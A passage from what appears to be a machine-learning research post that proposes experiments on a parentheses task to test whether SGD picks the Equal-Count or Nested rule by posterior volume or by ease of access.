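The parentheses task would suit a decisive test, because the two solutions are known and easy to tell apart. One could take some networks that follow Equal-Count and others that follow Nested, and train both groups further on the data with "almost equal" strings at a constant learning rate. If SGD selects by volume, both groups should approach the same mixture of rules. If it selects by ease of access, networks should keep the rule they started with, even though new networks trained on the same data learn Nested more often. Networks might also keep their rule because switching takes too long, but then volume would not decide the outcome of training at practical lengths.

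Another test would keep the data fixed and give different layers different learning rates. This changes the path of SGD but not the loss or the prior, so every volume and λ stays the same. If SGD samples the posterior, it would still find each rule as often as before, so a change in the proportions would mean that the path affects which rule it finds. The experiment with natural gradient descent was a rough version of this test, but it had no known solutions to count.

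Both tests would need an estimate of the total volume belonging to each rule, which λ̂ at a single network does not give. One could then look for datasets that change the ratio of the volumes but not the time a network takes to learn each rule, and check whether the proportions still follow the volumes.
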